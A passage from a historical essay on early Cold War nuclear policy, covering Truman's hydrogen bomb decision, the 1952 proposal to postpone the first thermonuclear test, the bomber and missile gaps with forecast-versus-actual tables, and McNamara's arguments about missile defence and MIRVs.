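Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly at their first meeting that Acheson shuttled between them instead. Acheson also talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, but he could not see why Stalin would hold back if the United States did, and according to Bundy neither man ever gave a solid reason. By 19 January Truman had read the Joint Chiefs' paper and thought it made good sense. Newspapers had begun to write about the Super, and he wanted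 to decide before a public debate forced him to.

The three men brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January. The meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said there was no choice.

In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced only that he had told the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He had also privately ordered work on the means of delivery, according to Foster's later Defense Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out programme. By then the news had broken that Klaus Fuchs, who had attended a conference on the Super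 at Los Alamos in 1946, had confessed to spying.

Truman's question addressed only the possibility that the Soviet Union would arm. In that case, arming is the better reply in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, as the earlier payoff table shows. The Joint Chiefs reasoned the same way. Finding out whether the Soviet Union might hold back would have required asking Moscow.

Lilienthal had also wanted a general review of military and diplomatic policy, hoping it would delay the Super. Acheson agreed to the review but not to the delay. Paul Nitze, who had just taken over policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting, and Truman received the resulting National Security Council paper, NSC-68, in April 1950. NSC-68 described a Soviet leadership bent on dominating the world and estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating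 surprise attack. It called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength, both conventional and nuclear.

NSC-68 rejected both preventive war and a promise never to use atomic weapons first, although Nitze had been inclined to support such a promise a few months earlier. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, after which American military spending more than tripled within three years. Conant had opposed the Super partly because he feared it would distract the country from conscription and conventional forces, but the United States ended up with both a larger army and the Super.

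### The first design fails

Truman had committed the country to a bomb that did not work. In *The H-Bomb*, Hirsch and Mathews (1990) reconstructed the story from a secret history that Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of the order, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant found that igniting the deuterium would take "spectacular" amounts of tritium. Making one kilogram of tritium in a reactor meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Fermi and Ulam then calculated that even if the fuel ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it.

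Ulam and Teller found a workable design in early 1951. Ulam proposed using the shock wave of a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, and Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation instead. Compressed fuel loses heat more slowly, so it can keep burning without large amounts of tritium. Bethe called the invention the result of "a series of accidents". One was that a test already planned for that spring happened to use radiation to heat and compress a small amount of fuel.

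Bethe thought Ulam and Fermi could have made their calculations before January 1950, because the data already existed. The proper answer to Truman's question would then have been that, as far as the Americans knew, neither country had a workable design. That would have weakened the case for hurrying, but the Joint Chiefs could still have argued for finding out whether the weapon was possible.

### The proposal to postpone the first test, 1952

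In April 1952 the State Department appointed Oppenheimer, Bush and three others to advise it on disarmament. The United States planned to explode its first device based on the new design that autumn, at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the test and seeking a mutual ban on thermonuclear explosions. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Nitze, later the proposal's main critic, among the officials at the panel's 6 May meeting.

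The panel combined two points that the advisers of 1949 had already made. No country could be confident that it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and other countries could detect a test from outside. American aircraft had detected the Soviet atomic test this way, by picking up its debris. In testimony two years later, Bush called an agreement not to test "self-policing", because any violation "would be immediately known". No inspector would have had to enter the Soviet Union, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching violations and exposing military secrets would hardly have arisen.

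The panel also thought that a ban would favour the United States. American and allied territory had more targets that suited a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union, with less fissile material, had more to gain from a weapon that produced a bigger explosion from each kilogram. A successful American test would show Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb could be built and push their government to hurry. Bush also told Acheson that it was wrong to hold the test just before a presidential election and leave the next administration to deal with the result.

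Nitze replied that if a ban favoured the United States, the Soviets would use it to catch up and then break it. He doubted that monitoring from outside would always work, and thought the Soviets would never admit inspectors if it failed. He also hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten Moscow into disarmament, although four years of atomic monopoly had not done so.

We can roughly quantify Nitze's worry about a Soviet violation. Officials expected to have weapons in the stockpile about 18 months after a successful test. The Americans took about 20 months to go from the Teller–Ulam idea to their test. Suppose both sides know the design on paper and are equally capable, and one breaks the ban with a test in month 0.

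| | Violator | Complying state |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Month 0 | Month 20 |
| First usable weapons | Month 18 | Month 38 |

For 20 months the complying state would have only atomic bombs against a rival with hydrogen bombs. Whether that was tolerable depended on the argument about reprisal. That argument was stronger for the United States in 1952 than in 1949 because its stockpile had grown to several hundred bombs. By the same logic, Stalin had little reason to sign a ban, because it would have preserved an American lead in atomic bombs and denied him the quickest way to offset it.

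A ban would also have needed a clear definition of a hydrogen bomb. Boosted fission bombs burn some fusion fuel, and the United States had tested one in 1951. Negotiators would have had to decide how much fusion to allow, and analysis of the debris might not have shown whether a test had exceeded that limit.

Acheson thought the programme had gone too far to stop. In October he and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's idea at the National Security Council, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead three days before the election. According to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950 60*, Truman had Gordon Dean, by then chairman of the AEC, send the news to President-elect Eisenhower at once.

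### The first thermonuclear tests

| Date | Country | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 ("Mike") | United States | 10 megatons | Teller–Ulam, with liquid deuterium; about 80 tons, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 ("Joe 4") | Soviet Union | About 400 kilotons | Fusion fuel in layers around a fission core; small enough for a bomb |
| 1 March 1954 ("Bravo") | United States | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam, with solid fuel; easily adapted for aircraft |
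| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | About 1.6 megatons | Similar to Teller–Ulam, with solid fuel; dropped from an aircraft |

A megaton equals a million tons of TNT. Mike was roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. York, writing before Russian figures were available, dated the last test to 23 November and put its yield at a few megatons.

The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on whether the term covers any weapon that uses fusion or only one whose power can be increased without limit. Historians who use the broader definition choose the test of August 1953. The Soviet government called that device a hydrogen bomb, and unlike Mike it could have become a practical weapon without much further work. York and Bethe choose November 1955. The 1953 device used a large amount of fissile material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and its design limited how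 powerful it could be made. York thought it was probably less powerful than the American all-fission bomb of 1952. The advisers of 1949 had objected to a weapon of unlimited power, so the later date is better for judging their advice.

The Soviet Union was nine months behind if measured by the first date and three years behind if measured by the second, so the choice of date changes how close the race appears. Using the first date, Strauss could say that Truman's decision had come "in the very nick of time".

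### Fallout as a source of information

The Soviet Union may have learned about the bomb's design from the American test itself. Hirsch and Mathews argue that debris from Mike could reveal the main secret of the design, that the fuel was strongly compressed. Compression packs the neutrons densely, so heavy nuclei near the explosion absorb many of them in quick succession and become unusual isotopes. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris. A laboratory could infer from the ratios of such isotopes that something had compressed the fuel much more than chemical explosives can.

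Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British had worked out the idea from Soviet debris of 1955 that the Americans had shared. He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about what a competent team would need to analyze Mike's debris and build a bomb. The timing is suggestive, but it would also fit a team that found the idea for itself. Hirsch and Mathews acknowledge that nobody knows whether the Soviets used the information, and later scholars have mostly concluded that Soviet equipment in 1952 was not good enough to extract it.

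In any case, the ten-megaton explosion showed Soviet physicists that a much better design than their own existed, just as Hiroshima had shown them that an atomic bomb would work. York thought that without this knowledge they would probably have taken some years longer to develop such a design themselves.

### What waiting would have cost

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed his advisers and held back from developing the hydrogen bomb while Stalin went ahead. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving fission bombs, testing boosted ones and studying fusion on paper. It would have detected the Soviet explosion of August 1953, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear, and started a crash programme. York expected this programme to take no longer than the real one, and probably less time because computers had improved, so the first American superbomb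 would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, by three years |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | United States, by roughly one to three years |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Anything from the United States by two months to the Soviet Union by five |

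York thought a Soviet lead of five months would have meant little, because a country needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to make them. The United States also had more than a thousand atomic bombs by the end of 1953. If these figures are right, Strauss was wrong to think that following the advisers would have left the country at Stalin's mercy.

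York's estimate assumes that American scientists would have found the Teller–Ulam design on schedule even if they had not been trying to build a Super. Bethe's account makes that doubtful. Teller got the idea from calculations for a test that was part of the response to the first Soviet bomb, and a government that had renounced the Super might have cancelled that test. If the Americans had taken two years longer and the Soviets had not, the Soviet lead could have reached two and a half years. The American atomic stockpile would then have had to deter the Soviet Union for much longer than York supposed, though it might well have been enough.

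Bundy accepted York's argument on technical grounds but not on political ones. A president who had refused to build the weapon and then watched the Soviets apparently succeed would have suffered severe political damage. McMahon had already hinted that Congress would react badly if Truman turned the programme down.

### Whether there was a missed chance

Bundy thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options put to him, a unilateral refusal and an all-out effort. But he complained that nobody had worked out a third, in which the United States would propose that neither country test a thermonuclear device, continue theoretical work in the meantime, and build the weapon if Moscow refused or cheated. He saw the essence of this idea in the Fermi–Rabi annex. Bundy had some stake in it, having been secretary to the 1952 panel. The historian Barton Bernstein also examined the 1952 proposal,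 in a 1989 article on whether it had been a missed opportunity.

Bundy went too far when he wrote that no one had presented Truman with a different choice. The memorandum that Lilienthal sent Truman in November 1949 said that the United States could probably detect a Soviet test, that two advisers, Fermi and Rabi, would renounce the Super only if the Soviets did the same, and that Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow first. Truman had all the parts of a test ban, but no one put them together and argued for the result. Fermi and Rabi did not lobby, and the three-man committee's staff kept to the business of their own agencies. Oppenheimer had warned that autumn that any control plan less strict than the American proposal at the United Nations would cause too much dispute inside the government to be ready in time.

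The main evidence against the thesis comes from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential, that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. Sakharov had joined the Soviet work on fusion in 1948, before Truman made his decision. He was not one of Stalin's confidants, but his judgement agrees with everything else known about Stalin's attitude to the atomic bomb.

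Sakharov's testimony is strongest as evidence against the plan of Oppenheimer and Conant, which relied on setting an example. It is weaker evidence against the conditional proposal, under which the United States would have built the weapon if the Soviet Union refused an agreement. If Stalin had said no in the spring of 1950, Truman would have lost a few months at a time when he had no workable design anyway. If Stalin had signed and cheated, the first Soviet test would have exposed him. The proposal had little chance of success, but making it would have risked little as long as the laboratories kept working on the theory.

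York thought the chance of a good outcome was well below even. He hoped that restraint might have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were both in power, because he thought they took arms limitation more seriously than Truman and Stalin had. Their record gives this only modest support. Stalin's successors tested the August 1953 device five months after his death and then built the 1955 bomb. In February 1955, after fallout from Bravo had alarmed people around the world, Eisenhower told reporters that he saw nothing to be gained from a ban on thermonuclear tests outside a general disarmament agreement.

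## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954–1961

A hydrogen bomb threatens another continent only if something can carry it there, so from 1954 American analysts tried to estimate how many long-range bombers, and later intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the Soviet Union was building. They published their forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA drafted and the State Department and armed services either approved or disputed in footnotes. Several bomber forecasts were more than six times too high, and some missile forecasts more than thirty times.

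### Ten bombers over Moscow

The Soviet Union first showed a four-engine jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at the May Day parade of 1954. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, ten Bisons apparently flew past the reviewing stand at a display in 1955, then circled back in different formations, so observers counted at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always under repair, analysts assumed that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in all. Probably only ten Bisons existed at the time. In July 1955 the Soviets also displayed the Bear, a large turboprop bomber.

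Before these displays, analysts had expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by that date. They assumed that Soviet factories would build about 15 Bisons a month, although they could not observe this production. They admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and that they had relied partly on judging what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, and it did.

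In July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, though the Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. The White House could now refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s, the main American heavy bomber (Pedlow and Welzenbach, *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974*, 1998). But Eisenhower could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights, so the public argument over the bomber gap continued.

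The official forecasts came down slowly. In May 1957 the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* put the Soviet force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The forecast for that summer had been 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, then on the White House staff, compared the next two annual estimates. The forecast for 1960 was 400–600 heavy bombers in the first and 100–200 in the second.

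### From Sputnik to the divided estimate of 1960

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, that October. In December the CIA (1957) and the other agencies estimated that the Soviets could have ten ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The agencies had detected only four launches from the new test range, two of which had carried satellites. They had chosen the figure of 500 arbitrarily to define a "substantial" force. The next year they again estimated that the Soviets could have 500 in 1962, or possibly 1961.

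Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's missile analysts accepted this as fact. But a panel of outside experts, which had expected 20 to 30 more test launches between November 1958 and July 1959, had seen only 15 by August. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the intelligence agencies stopped treating it as a crash effort.

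Analysts then produced a lower forecast, which became a political problem for the administration. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress there was no gap, explaining that analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing that followed, wanted to know why the basis for the estimates had changed.

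Nobody had good evidence for either end of the new forecast of Soviet missile numbers. Analysts had calculated the low end from the output of one missile factory and the high end from the output of two. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers was on his way to photograph two of the most likely sites when the Soviets shot him down on 1 May, which ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August the intelligence agencies issued an estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes and three competing forecasts.

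### Satellite photographs and the count

Corona, a secret satellite programme that returned film to earth by parachute, delivered its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union that same month. The resolution was poorer than the U-2's, but the satellites covered far more ground. In December one of them photographed an ICBM site.

Two other discoveries helped to explain the missing missiles. In October 1960 a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at the test range and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. American analysts took months to piece this together, but they learned from it that the Soviets were already developing a replacement for their first ICBM, the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have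 many missiles.

Satellites photographed two ICBM complexes that summer. In September a new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts believed they had good coverage of only just over half the territory suited to ICBMs. But they now knew what to look for, because the launch areas at the test range closely resembled those in the field.

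The table compares the forecasts with later counts. The bomber counts are year-end figures from Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), and the missile counts are from Parkinson and Potter. The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Subject | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
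|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | – | 105 |
| 1956 | Heavy bombers, mid-1960 | About 800 | – | 121 |
| 1957 | Heavy bombers and tankers, 1960 | 400–600 | – | 121 |
| 1958 | Heavy bombers and tankers, 1960 | 100–200 | – | 121 |
| December 1957 | ICBMs, between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 500 | – | 4 to 38 |
| 1958 | ICBMs, 1962 | 500 | – | 38 |
| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
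| February 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers at that time | 10–25 | About 50 | 4 |
| September 1961 | ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | 91 |

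The main forecast for August 1960 is the CIA's. The Army and Navy expected 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 200 in mid-1963. By June 1961 they had cut their mid-1961 figure to "a few".

The Soviets had so few SS-6s because the missile was a poor weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and burned a very cold liquid fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. In September 1961, analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for something better. Meanwhile, the Soviets had built many shorter-range missiles. The analysts estimated that they had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most aimed at Europe.

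### Why the errors ran upward

Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have, and Soviet secrecy made this possible. At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. As in Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, photographs would have shown the Americans where to aim. They would also have shown how few targets there were. But the bluff and the secrecy also encouraged the United States to build the forces that Khrushchev most needed to prevent.

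The Air Force, which would operate the American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest missile forecasts. Its warnings predated the Bison. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a presidential commission on air power had called in January 1948 for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. Air Force officers may well have believed their missile figures, but they defended the figures in a way that made them hard to refute. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, they insisted that the missing missiles could be in places the U-2 had not photographed.

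The high figures reached a larger audience through the 1960 election. John Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviets get ahead. Day reports the claim that Kennedy had no access to the intelligence, but according to a National Security Agency recollection released by the Defense Department, the government briefed him as a candidate. The briefing might not have changed his mind, because in August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 ICBMs on launchers by the following summer.

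Analysts also had more to fear from underestimating Soviet strength than from overestimating it. In August 1960, the Air Force forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviets would be able to damage most American bomber bases in a single salvo. An analyst who missed that danger would have helped to cause a catastrophe, which was worse than wasting money by exaggerating it.

Suppose each missile by which a forecast falls short does nine times as much harm as each missile by which it overshoots. The forecast that minimises expected harm is then the number with a 90 per cent chance of being high enough. If an analyst in 1960 thought every number from 0 to 200 equally likely, that forecast would be 180, which is 80 above the middle of the range. With the September 1961 range of 10 to 25, it would be between 23 and 24, only about six above the middle, so better evidence reduces the bias even if the analyst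 is just as cautious.

### American orders and the Minuteman force

In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower had requested. The U-2 photographs helped him resist further demands but did not undo the orders already placed. Norris and Cochran record that Boeing delivered the last of 744 B-52s in October 1962, more than six years after the first U-2 flights.

The missile gap had a larger effect on American forces because Kennedy had promised to close it before he took office. In February 1961 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters at a background briefing that there was no gap. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* called this the administration's first embarrassment. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and for enough factory capacity to double production of Minuteman, a new solid-fuel ICBM that crews could launch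 from underground silos within minutes.

The September estimate removed the original reason for hurrying, but the build-up continued. Shapley, in her biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, calls the 1961–1964 build-up the largest in American peacetime history and says the defence budget rose from $41 billion to $49 billion. The United States also finished deploying its own cumbersome first generation of missiles, more than 180 Atlas and Titan I missiles. The last Atlas squadrons became operational in late 1962, and by April 1965 the Air Force had taken every missile of both types off alert.

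Some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minutemen. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara conceded to White House advisers that about 450 would do as well as the 950 then planned, but said that 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress. By the end of 1964 he had settled on 1,000, which the Air Force reached in April 1967. McNamara had kept the number below what those commanders wanted, but if Halberstam's account is right, domestic politics influenced it more than any forecast of Soviet missiles did.

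### Cuba and the Soviet build-up

In July 1961, military and intelligence chiefs discussed a surprise attack on the Soviet Union at a National Security Council meeting, according to a record published in The American Prospect (1994). The magazine reports that some of them apparently expected American missile superiority by late 1963, perhaps enough for a successful first strike. This does not mean that Kennedy intended to order one, but Soviet ICBMs stood on unprotected launchers, and a Soviet planner could not safely assume that he never would.

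In October 1961 Kennedy had McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announce that American nuclear forces could survive an attack and destroy the attacker. Reeves says in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy edited the speech line by line because he feared that other countries had believed his campaign rhetoric. The speech showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew he had been bluffing.

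In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. He lacked ICBMs but already had plenty of these missiles, so this was a quick way to make up the shortfall. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which aim mattered more. He withdrew the missiles that autumn, after Kennedy blockaded the island, promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

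The Soviet Union then built up its ICBM force at home. It had about 220 second-generation ICBMs in 1965 and more than 1,000 ICBMs by the end of the decade. It would probably have built several hundred in any case, as both Penkovsky and the September 1961 estimate had expected. In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara conceded that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. He thought Soviet planners had feared the United States might eventually be able to disarm them in a first strike.

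The next table gives the total arsenals, using rounded government figures for the United States and rounded outside estimates for the Soviet Union. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives somewhat higher American totals of 369 for 1950 and 3,057 for 1955. The megatonnage figures and the last column come from Norris and Cochran.

| Year | American warheads | American explosive power (megatons) | Soviet warheads | Soviet warheads on long-range bombers, ICBMs and submarines |
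|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 10 | 5 | None |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 2,880 | 200 | No count (120 in 1956) |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 20,491 | 1,600 | 386 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 15,153 | 6,100 | 885 |

In 1960, when Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, the United States had more than eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked that year and then fell as smaller warheads replaced the largest bombs.

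### Whether worst-case planning was prudent

McNamara defended his decisions in the same 1967 speech. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, but that the 1961 decision had been "necessitated by a lack of accurate information". Missiles and silos take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a threat may respond too late.

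This is a good defence of the choices made before the satellites, though American officials had more evidence than they used. The CIA's Roland Inlow calculated that a Soviet force of 500 ICBMs would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and analysts saw no sign of them. Suppose that in early 1960 analysts thought a large deployment as likely as not, and gave themselves a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one site if the deployment existed. After finding none, they should have lowered the probability to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. That would still have justified precautions, but not the Air Force's reaction of raising its forecast for 1963 from 640 to 700.

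Some precautions also gave the Soviet Union more reason to respond than others. Eisenhower's government kept some bombers ready to take off within about fifteen minutes and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in November 1960. These steps protected the American ability to retaliate whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred. A large force of ICBMs also gave the United States more means of attacking Soviet missiles on their launchers, which gave the Soviets more reason to respond. People who argued from the worst case usually considered the danger of having too few missiles but not this reaction.

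McNamara's defence is weakest on the final size of the Minuteman force. Doubling factory capacity in March 1961 was a sensible precaution, because the government could leave the extra capacity unused. But by the time he settled on 1,000 missiles in 1964, analysts had been studying satellite photographs for four years, and their September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 had proved correct.

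## Missile defence, multiple warheads and the first limits, 1967–1972

By the mid-1960s the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, but it could not tell what the Soviet Union would build over the next five years or how well those weapons would work. Two new technologies made those questions urgent: anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), designed to shoot down incoming warheads, and multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit ABMs tightly and to freeze the number of missile launchers. They did not limit MIRVs, and their arsenals of long-range warheads kept growing.

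### How a defence can drive offence

Suppose country A relies for its safety on 200 missiles with one warhead each, and country B builds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. A can cancel the defence by adding 100 warheads. With MIRV, it can do this without building new missiles, by putting three warheads instead of one on 50 of those it already has.

| Step | A's missiles | A's warheads | B's interceptors | Warheads that get through |
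|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B builds a defence | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| A puts three warheads on 50 missiles | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| B's interceptors fail, or B scraps them | 200 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

B has paid for 100 interceptors and is no safer than before. If the interceptors do not work, B is in more danger than if it had never built them.

A also has to act before it knows how large B's defence will be, because new warheads take years to develop. If A expects 300 interceptors, it adds 300 warheads. If B then builds only 64, A can land 436 warheads instead of the original 200.

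MIRV also makes striking first more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 200 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two accurate warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With single warheads, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 100 silos and has none left, while its victim still has 100 missiles. With three warheads on every missile, 134 missiles can attack all 200 silos, leaving the attacker 66. The victim would not be fully disarmed, because its missiles on submarines at sea would survive. But a government that fears losing its silos has reason to fire early in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that MIRVs are widely considered among the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy for this reason.

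### McNamara's argument

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow. American analysts also suspected that a much larger network of new missile sites was a nationwide ABM system, but it turned out to be a defence against aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted to match the Soviet system.

McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, opposed this. In December 1966 he and his deputy, Cyrus Vance, advised President Johnson that an American ABM system to protect cities from a Soviet attack would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces. The risk of attack would be no lower and the damage about the same, according to McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. In a discussion within the government, he gave figures to support the argument. If the United States spent $10 billion on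 defences and the Soviet Union did nothing, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens and the reply only 15 million Americans. Soviet planners could not accept that, so they would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its defences and its offensive forces, and McNamara expected this to go on for two decades.

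Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 and argued that missile defences would set off a race in offensive weapons. It is not obvious to most people that protecting their own citizens threatens anybody. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Johnson failed to persuade Kosygin, so McNamara explained the argument at length. The newspaper report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* (Gwertzman, 1967) says Kosygin replied only that he saw nothing provocative in the Soviet system.

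McNamara made the case publicly in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, in the speech that also explained the overbuilding of the early 1960s. He began with what he called assured destruction, a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the attacker's society. Neither country could take that capability away from the other. According to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them, if they arrived, would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

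He then described what he called the action–reaction phenomenon. Whatever the two sides intended, he said, a build-up of offensive or defensive weapons by one would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and even a realistic possibility of a build-up could do so. He also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons. Once a weapon worked well, he said, people in many quarters pressed the government to buy far more than it needed.

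These are two different explanations of an arms race. Action and reaction is a version of the security dilemma. Momentum comes from inside a country and would continue even if the rival did nothing.

McNamara had contributed to the momentum himself. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes a private conversation of December 1962 in which McNamara advised President Kennedy to take any reasonable estimate of the strategic forces the country needed and "double it and buy it". Even in 1967 he told his audience that security depended on planning for the worst plausible case. If both governments followed that advice, each would respond to a larger force than the other had built.

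### The American ABM decision

McNamara argued for most of the speech that missile defences would be futile, then announced that the United States would build a missile defence system. It would cost $5 billion and protect the country against China, which the Pentagon expected to have 10 to 50 crude ICBMs by the mid-1970s. According to Gwertzman, officials estimated that such a force could kill between five and ten million Americans without a defence and fewer than one million with one. McNamara rejected a $40 billion system against the Soviet Union because the Soviets could defeat it by sending more warheads or dummies.

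The defence would use two kinds of interceptor. Spartan would intercept warheads above the atmosphere, and Sprint would attack the remaining ones in their last 25 miles of flight. Neither had yet been tested in an interception.

China was a real concern but not the only reason for the decision. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had reminded him that the system would also give Minuteman missiles significant protection against a Soviet attack (Rostow 1967, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*). Morton Halperin, who worked for McNamara at the time, later explained the small system aimed at China as a compromise that gave everyone something. Johnson did not want Republicans to accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, or to break openly with either the Joint Chiefs or McNamara.

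A further reason, according to a RAND Corporation analyst in Time's *The Missing Card*, was that the United States needed something to trade in talks with Moscow. After the announcement, Senator William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would soon be thick. McNamara himself expected strong pressure to expand it.

Fulbright was wrong, mainly because voters living near the proposed sites did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs. In 1969 President Nixon moved the defence away from cities to the Minuteman fields and renamed it Safeguard. That August the Senate approved it only with the vice-president's casting vote.

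### Why the United States deployed MIRV

The American military first flight-tested MIRVs in August 1968. The Air Force began deploying Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970, and the Navy sent Poseidon to sea in 1971, usually with about ten warheads on each missile.

Some of this was a reaction to forecasts of Soviet defences that were mostly never built. In its budget for fiscal year 1967, the administration had accelerated Poseidon as a hedge against a full Soviet ABM system. The Soviets had planned more interceptors around Moscow but finished only 64 launchers.

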